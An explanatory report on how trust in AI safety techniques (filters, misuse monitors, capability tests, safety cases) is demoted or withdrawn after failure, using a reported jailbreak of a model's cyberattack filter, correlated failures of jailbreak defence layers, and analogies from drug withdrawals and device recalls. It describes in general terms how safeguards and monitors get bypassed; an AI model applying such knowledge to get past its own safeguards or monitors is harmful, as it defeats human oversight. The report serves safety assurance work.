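# Withdrawing trust from an AI safety technique after it fails

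## Relying on a safety technique and ceasing to rely on it

A safety technique is a method for making an AI system safer or for showing that it is safe. Common examples are filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that track what a model does, and tests for dangerous abilities. These techniques sometimes fail after people have come to depend on them. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model with filters against requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model that got past those filters, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter against the reported method and made the model available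 again on 1 July.

People disagreed about how bad the failure was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and no reason to recall a product. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, took a similar view in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Part of the disagreement concerns reliance, or how much a decision depends on a technique working. If the decision to release Fable 5 had depended on its filters stopping every bypass, a single successful bypass would have been enough to undo it. Anthropic said it had expected some bypasses to succeed and had other protections in place for when they did.

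### What a safety case contains

Developers can use a safety case to record what they rely on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the method for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case contains claims about the system, evidence such as test results and records, and arguments, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as rules that bridge the gap between what people know or assume and the claim in question.

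Suppose a developer wants to argue that a model is safe to release, and the danger is that it could help with cyberattacks. The developer first claims that the model cannot invent new kinds of attack, and cites as evidence its failure on a set of hard hacking exercises. The model could still help with familiar attacks, so the developer adds a filter and reports that hired testers seldom got past it in two hundred hours of trying. A few users will still get past the filter, so the developer also adds a monitor that looks for signs of misuse across each account's conversations and suspends the account if it finds them. In a trial, the monitor caught most of the test accounts the developer had set up to misuse the model.

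Readers most easily overlook the arguments in such a case. Two hundred hours of testing are evidence of what attackers will achieve only if the testers are at least as able and as motivated as the attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a much fuller case of this kind and lists the assumptions it depends on. The testers' requests must resemble those of real attackers, and the filters in the trial must be no stronger than the ones in service. The testers must be more competent on average than the individual novices the developer is worried about. The model must also behave in the trial as it will after release. If any of these assumptions is false, the case can fail even though every number in it is correct. Feakins and colleagues object that one published AI template places evidence directly under a claim, with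 no argument in between.

A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it stands, breaks a step in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear higher up. In the invented case above, a working bypass is a defeater for the claim about the filter.

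Under the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a claim with a standing defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. The same holds when investigators cannot settle the doubt either way, which puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues also looked at a fragment of a case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. They add that a claim with several different lines of support might fare better.

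### Four ways in which a trusted technique fails

A safety case should hold for as long as the system is in use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that auditors keep checking the case after release and revoke the system's certification if new evidence invalidates the case. The implications of a technique's failure for systems already in use depend on how it failed.

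Attackers may break a safety technique, usually with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. A jailbreak is urgent for a released system because the same filter normally protects every user's copy, so a method that works for one attacker will work for the next. It is also the easiest failure to repair in place if the developer runs the model on its own servers. In the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays people who report jailbreaks, updates its model and filters every 24 hours, and promises to correct any rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues admit that the one-month period is arbitrary, and they expect attacks to improve after release as more people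 try.

A technique can also stop working without an attacker, when a newer model no longer meets its assumptions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for long stretches. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI concluded that a test should match the length and kind of task that a model will meet in real use. The old tests may still be good evidence about older models that do only short tasks, but it would be a mistake to apply their results to the new model. The tests can also become inadequate for an older model if users connect it to new software or if it keeps learning after release.

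Tests of dangerous abilities can also stop providing evidence of safety as models improve. Many are rule-out tests, which treat a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues set out the reasoning behind them in 2024. Experts think of ways to cause a catastrophe and devise easier "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that cannot do the proxy cannot do the real task. They then train the model on the proxy tasks to make sure that it isn't failing for lack of practice. If a model passes, the test isn't faulty, but the developer has lost its evidence of safety and needs another kind. A pass does not prove that the model is dangerous, because the proxy is easier than the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, holds that a model with dangerous capabilities requires explicit mitigations against misuse.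 In the small example, the developer would then have to rely on the filter and the monitor in place of the test. The test remains evidence of safety for earlier models that failed it, as long as nobody has improved them since.

Finally, better evidence may show that a technique never worked as its users claimed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters that give reasons why a claim might be false from those that give reasons why its evidence might be unreliable, and this failure is of the second kind. For example, the hacking exercises might have been run so badly that a model which could have solved them did not. Unlike the filter in the earlier paragraphs, which worked until someone broke it, this test would already have been useless when the model was released. Someone therefore has to reopen the decision to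 release each system that the developer cleared on the strength of the test, including systems that have caused no trouble. Until then, the absence of incidents is only weak evidence of safety, since the harm in question may be rare or slow to come to light.

In all four situations, it is important to say exactly what has failed. Gohar and colleagues want every record of a defeater to name the component it affects, because people otherwise tend to ignore the failure or generalise it too far. A bypass of one company's filter for cyberattacks is a reason to look hard at other filters of the same design, but it doesn't prove that filters are useless.

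### Degrees of trust

Trust in a technique is a matter of degree, and the running system and the safety case can treat the same technique differently.

| Degree of trust | In the running system | In the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on alone | In use | The claim falls if the technique fails |
| One layer among several | In use | The claim rests on it together with other techniques |
| Kept but not counted | In use | The claim has to hold without it |
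| Removed | Not in use | It plays no part |

Relying on one technique alone makes sense only if that technique almost never fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no AI safety technique is that good, and favours defence in depth, which means having several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. How much this helps depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. But if they share a weakness, so that whatever beats one beats them all, which engineers call common-cause failure, the chance is one in ten. That is ten times worse than relying on a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

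Some evidence suggests that AI safeguards fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven layers of jailbreak defence around one model. In all fifteen pairs of layers that the experimenters could measure, the two layers tended to fail on the same attacks, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 (zero would mean no association). More attacks got through the whole stack than multiplying the layers' individual failure rates would predict. Most of the association vanished when the experimenters grouped the attacks by difficulty, which suggests that hard attacks tend to beat most defences, whatever their design. Developers have most to fear from hard attacks, so this explanation is little help to them. The experiment covered only attacks within a single exchange on one model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

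A safety case can also hide a shared weakness in its evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case in which one listed defeater, or reason the argument might fail, is that two separate claims rest on the same method of testing by proxy. If the method is bad, both claims lose that support. The worked case also shows the benefit of relying on several safeguards. It adds oversight and other safeguards to an older case that argued only that the model was unable to do harm. Many defeaters that would be fatal to the older argument on its own do less damage to the new one.

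Demotion means relying on a technique less, without necessarily ceasing to use it. A developer who used to rely on a filter alone and now counts it as one layer beside a monitor has demoted it. Withdrawal is a further step, in which the developer stops counting the technique as evidence or protection at all. "Withdrawal" can also mean taking a product off the market, and either kind can happen without the other. Fable 5 went off the market in June 2026, while Anthropic kept its filters and strengthened them. A developer might also remove a discredited test from its safety case and keep the model on sale, if enough other evidence supports the claim.

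A weakened technique is often worth keeping because attackers have limited time and patience. A filter that takes an expert ten hours to beat will still stop someone who gives up after one. Clymer and colleagues use this idea in their 2025 case, estimating risk by comparing the time needed to get past the safeguards with the time a novice would be willing to spend. UK AISI found that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. That is a large gain in protection, even though its testers eventually got through every system they tried.

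The claim that "the filter blocks requests for help with attacks" is false once a bypass is in circulation, even if the filter still deters many people. The developer can replace it with a weaker claim, for instance that a bypass takes an expert many hours, but must then check whether the weaker claim is enough to support the conclusion that the model is safe to release. Often it will not be, and the developer will have to find other support or narrow the release. If the developer cannot say how much a damaged filter still contributes, it can leave the filter running and argue as though it were absent. Removing a technique makes sense when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. False alarms are one drawback of filters, and Anthropic concedes that the filter it added in June flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

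Reinstatement means restoring a demoted technique or a withdrawn product after new evidence or repair. Anthropic's evidence for bringing Fable 5 back included the new filter's block rate of over 99% against Amazon's method. That is good evidence about one method but much weaker evidence about the next one somebody finds. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should merely restore the earlier level of confidence or raise it further because the case has survived a challenge. A first flaw might also make a second more likely, in which case even a full repair would leave confidence lower than it was.

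Regulators, manufacturers and engineers in other fields have been making such decisions for much longer than AI developers have. The same questions apply to each case, in those fields and in AI. How did people withdraw trust, and who had the power to do it? What happened to the products, decisions and arguments that relied on the technique? How long did people keep relying on it after the first good evidence that it had failed?

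## How medicines are withdrawn after approval

Regulators approve drugs based on trials that are usually too small and too short to reveal rarer harms. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 20,000, a trial with 3,000 volunteers will most likely miss this harm. Pharmacovigilance means looking for such harms once a drug is on sale and deciding what to do about them.

### From a suspicion to a decision

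Withdrawing a medicine usually begins with a spontaneous report. A doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a drug caused a reaction and tells the regulator or the manufacturer, and the report goes into a database. The reporter needs only a suspicion, but many suspicions are never reported. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, cite a review of hospital admissions for drug reactions which concluded that physicians seldom report such reactions.

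Analysts then search the database for signals, meaning a drug and a reaction that turn up together more often than one would expect. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share among all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

If the reaction is liver injury, *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention liver injury, and *b* is the number that do not. For all other drugs in the database, *c* and *d* are the corresponding counts.

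| | Liver injury | Other reactions only | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 39,800 | 40,000 |

Liver injury appears in 20 of the drug's 400 reports (5%) and in 200 of the 40,000 reports for other drugs (0.5%), so the ratio of the two shares is 10. A ratio of 1 would mean liver injury made up the same share of reports for this drug as for the others. One widely used screening rule flags a drug for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the reaction, and a statistical test suggests the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

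A ratio as high as 10 is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely. The database holds only reports, so nobody can tell from it how many people took the drug without trouble. Doctors may prescribe the drug mainly to people whose livers are already diseased, or a newspaper story about one case may have led doctors to report others that they would normally have let pass. The ratio also depends on what else people report, so a low ratio does not show that a drug is safe. If a separate scare brought in 3,600 reports of headaches with the same drug, the liver reports would go from 20 out of 400 to 20 out of 4,000 and the ratio would drop to 1, although the drug would be no safer for the liver.

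Investigators next try to establish whether the drug caused the reaction. They check the individual reports to see whether the reaction began after the patient started the drug, whether it cleared up when the patient stopped, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. If they have the data, they also compare large groups of patients who did and did not take the drug. Suspected reactions are often not investigated this thoroughly. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) describes a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions published as case reports in five medical journals in 1997. Of these, 52 had received no further detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three.

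The regulator can require the label to list the reaction, with a prominent warning if the danger is serious, or restrict use by telling doctors not to give the drug to certain patients. It can also suspend the licence while it investigates, or revoke it for good. Manufacturers sometimes withdraw a drug before a regulator forces them to. In this report's terms, a restriction is a demotion and revoking the licence is a withdrawal. Regulators do not have to take these steps in order, and two regulators may respond differently to the same harm. The diabetes drug troglitazone came off the British market because of deaths from liver damage, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first kept it on sale with a label that called for closer liver monitoring.

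### How long withdrawal has taken

In a 2016 review, Onakpoya and colleagues measured the time between the first suspicion that a medicine causes harm and its withdrawal. They searched the World Health Organization's list of banned and restricted products, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases for medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of a suspected adverse reaction. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 182, mostly herbal or over-the-counter products and those that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the earliest report of the reaction that led to the withdrawal and noted the best evidence that existed before the year any country first withdrew the product.

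The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was 6 years, but a quarter of the products took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years. Reports of harm have tended to come sooner after launch for newer drugs, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. But drugs with earlier first reports were not withdrawn any faster after those reports.

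The delays are measured from the first report, which may have been a single ambiguous case, so regulators did not necessarily have proof for six years before acting. The review also covers only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it omits false alarms and harmful drugs that are still on sale. Delays for newer drugs may look shorter than they are, because the data would not include a drug launched in 2000 and withdrawn twenty years after the first report.

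For 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, which describe individual patients or small groups of them. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 7%. Case reports have become less dominant over time. They were the basis for 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% among those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group had only 26 drugs. Regulators have often withdrawn drugs on evidence far too weak to get them approved. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients while the facts are uncertain, but some of the withdrawn drugs may have been harmless.

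Countries also often disagreed about which products to withdraw. Only 43 of the 462 products (9%) left the market worldwide, and 179 (39%) left it in a single country. Withdrawals were rarest in Africa, where 39% of countries lack adequate regulatory capacity, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Onakpoya and colleagues.

Reported deaths do not always lead to quick withdrawal. A 2015 study by Onakpoya and colleagues covers 95 drugs for which regulators or manufacturers gave deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death and another 12 in the second year. The other 38 took longer, and the delay had not consistently shortened in sixty years. Case reports were the evidence for 83% of the withdrawals. Sixteen of the drugs stayed on sale in some countries after at least two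 other countries had withdrawn them.

The delay before a drug is withdrawn seems to depend on the kind of harm. The average delay after the first reported death was 13 years when the deaths came from overdoses and 4 years when patients had taken normal doses. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), a smaller review of 25 weight-loss drugs, found a similar pattern. The median time from first report to withdrawal was 7 years for drugs that led to abuse or dependence and half a year for drugs that damaged the heart.

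Later events sometimes supported the decision to withdraw a drug. Deaths from asthma fell markedly in New Zealand after the inhaled drug fenoterol came off the market there. In other cases it remained unclear whether the drug had caused the harm, and regulators changed their minds. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden reinstated it in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Elsewhere it stayed on sale with a changed label.

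### Makena's approval and the trial that failed

The American drug Makena, by contrast, came off the market because better evidence no longer showed that it worked. Makena was an injection of a synthetic hormone, hydroxyprogesterone caproate. Women who had already had a premature baby received it weekly during a later pregnancy to reduce the risk of another premature birth.

The FDA had approved Makena conditionally. Normally a company must show that a drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, or that it improves a measurement that reliably predicts such a benefit. Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval for drugs against serious illnesses, which lets the company rely on a measurement that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then generally run a trial to confirm the benefit, and if the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw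 the approval by an expedited procedure. The FDA drug centre's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) describe withdrawal as the well-known consequence of such a failure.

Makena was meant to improve the baby's health, but researchers measured the length of the pregnancy instead. The evidence came from the Meis trial, which studied 463 women at 19 American university centres and ended in 2002. Among the women on Makena, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The researchers had not planned to test whether the babies were healthier, and a later analysis found no statistically significant improvement. The placebo group's rate was also unexpectedly high. The researchers had assumed that about 37% of untreated women would give birth early, which is about the same as the rate among the women on Makena.

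In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for preventing illness and death in newborns. The drug centre approved Makena on 3 February 2011, only on its third submission, after new research had shown that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks were at greater risk than babies born at term. As a condition of approval, the company had to complete a second trial.

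That second trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries and ran from 2009 to 2018. Its two main measures were birth before 35 weeks and an index of death and serious illness in newborns.

| Outcome | Meis trial: Makena | Meis trial: placebo | PROLONG: Makena | PROLONG: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
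| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Death or serious illness of the newborn | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

None of the differences in PROLONG was statistically significant. AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which owned Makena at the time, announced that the trial had failed on 8 March 2019. On 29 October the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies. They also voted 13 to 3 that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that Makena prevented premature births.

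The drug centre argued that a positive trial followed by a larger negative one does not amount to substantial evidence, though it did not claim that PROLONG had proved the Meis trial wrong. It considered no risk acceptable without a demonstrated benefit, and Makena's known risks included blood clots and depression. The FDA also compared the two trials with three randomised trials in other high-risk pregnancies and three observational studies. Only the Meis trial had found a significant benefit. The drug centre wrote that the agency would not have approved Makena in 2011 if it had known all this.

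### The case for keeping Makena

On 5 October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw Makena, and AMAG asked for a hearing nine days later. Covis Pharma then bought AMAG and took over the defence. The drug centre could not decide the matter itself. It had to argue its case against Covis, and the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist would decide. Celia Witten, an official from the FDA's centre for biological medicines, presided over the hearing. Witten (2023) reports in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* that the FDA granted the hearing on 18 August 2021, ten months after AMAG's request. Preparations took another fourteen months, during which the two sides argued over documents and procedure, and the hearing took place on 17–19 October 2022.

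Covis Pharma (2022) argued that PROLONG had tested the drug on the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States, chiefly in Russia and Ukraine, and they were at lower risk than the women in the Meis trial. Covis said the trial could not have detected a benefit because there were so few premature births in either group. The company also questioned how clinics in Russia and Ukraine had dated the women's earlier premature births. It wanted the FDA to narrow the approval to women at high risk and to leave Makena on the market while it ran a new trial. Makena had been standard treatment for a decade, and no other drug was approved for the purpose. Covis warned that if Makena were withdrawn, women might turn to versions mixed by compounding pharmacies, which do not have to meet the same manufacturing standards. The FDA had also let two other drugs, Iressa and ProAmatine, stay on sale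 after their confirmatory studies failed.

Some patients told the hearing that Makena had helped them. A speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance said withdrawal would not affect all women equally. Premature birth is more common among Black women in the United States, and about 60% of the women in the Meis trial were Black. She argued that evidence that the drug worked for American women of colour should count for more than a failure to show that it worked for white women in Europe. Other speakers wanted Makena withdrawn. Some recalled DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women for over thirty years before its harm to their children became clear. A recent study had also reported more cancer among people whose mothers had taken Makena's active ingredient, but the FDA considered this evidence inconclusive.

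The most serious argument for keeping Makena was that it might help high-risk women, since a drug can fail on average and still help a minority. But the data gave this little support. The drug centre found no benefit in PROLONG for Black women, American women or any other group the researchers had specified in advance. In the Meis trial, Makena had worked about as well for lower-risk women as for higher-risk women, so a lower-risk population could not easily explain why the effect disappeared. Covis's evidence for a high-risk group came from 87 of PROLONG's 1,708 women, and the company itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating". Dr Ellenberg, one of the advisers, pointed out that the small number of premature births would matter if the results had leaned towards a benefit without reaching significance, but they had not.

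The two sides also disagreed about whether a new trial would be easier with the drug on or off the market. Covis cited surveys of patients and doctors to argue for keeping it on the market. One adviser agreed, because women might hesitate to join a trial of a drug that the FDA had just withdrawn. Most of the others thought that women would refuse to risk a placebo if they could get Makena from their doctor, and the committee's patient representative said that she would have found a way to get it herself. Witten agreed with the majority but thought that a drug's approval should depend mainly on its benefits and risks, rather than on how easy it would be to run a trial.

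All fifteen voting advisers found that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to babies. Thirteen said the evidence did not show Makena to be effective, one said it did, and one abstained. Fourteen voted against leaving it on the market during a new trial. Several who voted against Makena did not claim to know it was useless. Ellenberg said the evidence had put everyone back where they were before anyone had studied the drug. Unresolved doubt therefore counted against Makena, as it does against a safety case under the method Barrett and colleagues use.

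### Removal, and the law of 2022

Witten recommended withdrawal on 19 January 2023. In March, Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily but asked for time to wind down sales. According to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*, Covis wanted at least 21 weeks, about the length of a full course of injections. BioPharma Dive reported that this would have allowed women already on the drug to finish their treatment. The drug centre preferred a formal order, telling the Pink Sheet that it would give more certainty than a promise to withdraw later and would take the generic versions off the market at the same time.

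The commissioner, Robert Califf, and the chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, refused the wind-down and withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023, with immediate effect. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In every earlier case, the manufacturer had complied once the FDA made its intentions clear. The approvals of eight generic versions ended the same day (FDA, 2023) because they depended on Makena's.

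It became illegal to ship any of these products between states, but some doses were already in pharmacies and doctors' offices. In *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, the FDA acknowledged that doctors might continue to use these doses and asked them to consider its findings first. Compounding pharmacies could still prepare the hormone under certain conditions.

Many doctors stopped prescribing Makena before the order. Covis reported that use of the treatment had already fallen by 45% since the publication of PROLONG. Many other doctors continued to prescribe it, and as late as 2022 professional societies were still recommending Makena or advising doctors to consider it. The formal decision mattered most for the patients of those who continued, and it came four years and a month after AMAG announced that the trial had failed.

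While the case was pending, Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval through the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which became law on 29 December 2022. The Act allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. By the date of approval, the agency must set the conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must then report on the trial's progress about every six months, and it breaks the law if it does not pursue the trial with due diligence.

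The Act also replaced the hearing with a simpler procedure. The FDA must give the company notice and an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing. It must invite public comments and publish its response to them. The company can ask for a meeting of an outside advisory committee only if no such committee has already advised on withdrawing that drug. None of this applied to Makena, as Witten notes, because the FDA had published its proposal before the Act became law.

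An earlier start to the trial would not have helped in Makena's case, since PROLONG began two years before the approval. The difficulty was recruitment. Most of the American women joined before February 2011, and after that the researchers had to rely on clinics abroad. The simpler procedure might have helped more, because the hearing took place two years after AMAG requested it. But the Act sets no deadline for the final decision, and would not have shortened the nineteen months the FDA took to propose withdrawal after the trial failed.

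## How defective devices and products are recalled

When the FDA withdrew Makena, some doses stayed in pharmacies and doctors' offices. In a recall, the manufacturer has to find products it has already sold and repair them or take them back. Recalls are far more common for medical devices than for drugs. Manufacturers began 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

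### Correction and removal

The federal rules in eCFR's *General Provisions* define a recall as a company's correction or removal of a marketed product that the FDA considers illegal and would take legal action against. If the violation is minor or there is none, the rules call the same step a market withdrawal.

In a correction, the manufacturer deals with the problem without moving the device. It might repair the device, update its software, change its label or arrange for doctors to monitor the patients who use it. In a removal, the manufacturer takes the device elsewhere, but may repair it and send it back. For example, new software may fix an error in how an insulin pump calculates doses, while a hardware fault may require taking the pump back.

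A correction lets patients keep a device they need, but it doesn't always solve the problem. GAO describes a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. The FDA warned doctors and hospitals about it in 2022, and two days later the manufacturer advised customers on what to do if a blockage occurred. In January 2024 the manufacturer announced updated instructions for use. By May it had received 77 complaints, some about brain injuries and deaths, and in July it told customers to remove the tubes and stop using them.

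### From the first report to the notice

Most recalls begin with reports of problems. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to their devices. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries normally only to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

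The FDA receives between two and four million reports a year and relies heavily on manufacturers to notice defects. GAO found that manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of recalls. However, a manufacturer can keep complaints to itself. ProPublica reports that before Philips began a recall of its breathing machines, it received thousands of complaints about them that it did not pass on to the FDA. In 2023, an FDA inspector visited a maker of warming blankets and learned that some blankets had burned patients. The company had not reported the burns. It began a recall in December 2024, nine months after the FDA sent it a warning letter.

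A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA then assesses the danger and assigns the recall to one of three classes. The class influences the recall's depth, or how far down the supply chain it extends. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* gives a usual depth for each class but allows exceptions.

| Recall class | Danger from using the device | Example | Recalls, 2020–2024 | Usual depth |
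|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood-pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 350 (9%) | Users |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Replacement joints in faulty bags that exposed them to oxidation | 3,468 (88%) | Retailers |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on the packaging | 116 (3%) | Wholesalers |

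Manufacturers can begin a recall before the FDA classifies it. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 working days to classify a Class I recall, down from 45 in 2020. Since November 2024 it has been testing early public alerts for some devices that may be highly dangerous. It issued one such alert three working days after the manufacturer began the recall.

The manufacturer also draws up a recall strategy, which covers how far down the distribution chain the recall goes, whether the public needs a warning, and how the company will check that the recall is working. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the factors to consider include the danger itself, how easily people can identify the product, whether users would notice the defect, and whether patients could still get essential products. Public warnings are for urgent cases in which other ways of stopping people from using the product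 seem inadequate.

The manufacturer must then promptly notify its direct customers. Under eCFR's *Recall communications*, the notice should identify the product by details such as lot or serial number, explain the hazard, give instructions and include an easy way to reply. Where necessary, the manufacturer should follow up with customers who do not respond. The FDA wants a reply even from customers who have none of the product left, because otherwise the manufacturer cannot tell whether they have none or did not read the notice.

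Customers who have resold the product must pass the notice to their own customers if the recall extends that far. If a customer has used the product to make something new, such as a food containing a contaminated ingredient, the new product may need its own recall, because its buyers would not recognise the original name or lot number.

### Checking that people acted

Manufacturers use effectiveness checks to find out whether customers received the recall notice and followed its instructions. The regulation sets five levels of checks. If a manufacturer had sold a faulty pump to 500 hospitals, it would contact all 500 at Level A, fewer than 500 but more than 50 at Level B, 50 at Level C, ten at Level D and none at Level E. The manufacturer also sends the FDA progress reports, usually every two to four weeks. According to eCFR's *Recall status reports*, these should give the number of customers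 who replied, the number who did not, and the quantity of products returned or corrected.

The FDA can do its own audit checks by visiting, telephoning or emailing some of the customers. These checks sometimes show that the manufacturer's list of customers is wrong. A hospital may have received the device but not the recall notice, or a hospital on the list may never have bought it. The FDA can then compare the list with invoices and shipping records and ask the manufacturer to notify the customers it missed.

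In practice, the FDA often skips this work. Officials told GAO that they lacked the staff to review many of the progress reports or make many audit visits, because they gave priority to Class I recalls and the early stages of the process. The agency had started to hire three more recall staff, but a federal hiring freeze in 2025 prevented it from filling the posts.

A recall is complete when the manufacturer has recovered all the products it could reasonably expect to recover, or has finished correcting them. The FDA terminates the recall once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts. Neither completion nor termination guarantees that every device has been found. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of completion but missed this target in 74% of cases, even though GAO allowed it 90 working days, which is more than three months. The Class I recalls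 that the FDA had terminated took a median of 610 working days from start to finish, or well over two years.

Delays at this stage can also harm patients. Trade associations told GAO that a device may appear to have an unresolved problem long after the manufacturer has fixed it. One said that patients might choose a less helpful treatment as a result. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in faster termination, but the argument is sound because slow reinstatement deprives patients of a device that works.

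### Voluntary and ordered recalls

All 3,934 recalls in GAO's data were voluntary, though in one the manufacturer acted after a formal request from the FDA. "Voluntary" is slightly misleading, because a company that refuses may face seizure of its products or a court injunction. The FDA can also order a device recall if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The order can also require the company to provide the names and addresses of everyone who received the device, according to the copy of the rules on Lexaris. After giving the company an opportunity for a hearing, the FDA can extend the order to a recall or cancel it. Congress gave the FDA this power in 1990, and the agency has used it four times, most recently in 1992.

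Voluntary recalls are usually faster than formal proceedings and, according to the FDA's manual, protect consumers equally well. But the FDA has less control over how manufacturers carry them out. It can recommend changes to a manufacturer's strategy but cannot insist on them, and it can require effectiveness checks only in an ordered recall. Officials told GAO about one manufacturer that did not want to alert the press to a danger that the FDA thought the public should know about. In such cases the FDA may issue its own warning, but some of the groups GAO interviewed said that conflicting messages confuse people. The FDA could switch to an ordered recall, but officials consider the procedure too slow and costly. GAO recommended that the health department assess whether the FDA needs more power over voluntary recalls, and the department said it would consider this.

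### Devices cleared because of a recalled one

Recalling a device may also cast doubt on later devices that other companies modelled on it. Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more devices already legally on sale, known as its predicates. Kushal Kadakia of Harvard Medical School told Yale Daily News (2023) that a manufacturer who can show this does not have to do new testing on the device. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, so devices can form a long chain, each relying on the one before.

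Suppose company A recalls an infusion pump because its alarm sometimes fails. Company B's pump, which the FDA had earlier cleared as equivalent to A's, keeps its clearance and stays on sale. The recall notices go only to A's customers and list only A's serial numbers, so the recall doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether B's alarm has the same fault. Company C can even use A's pump as the predicate for a new device, meaning the existing device to which the new one is shown to be equivalent. The law bars manufacturers from using a predicate that the FDA itself has taken off the market, but this rule seldom applies because manufacturers nearly always recall devices voluntarily.

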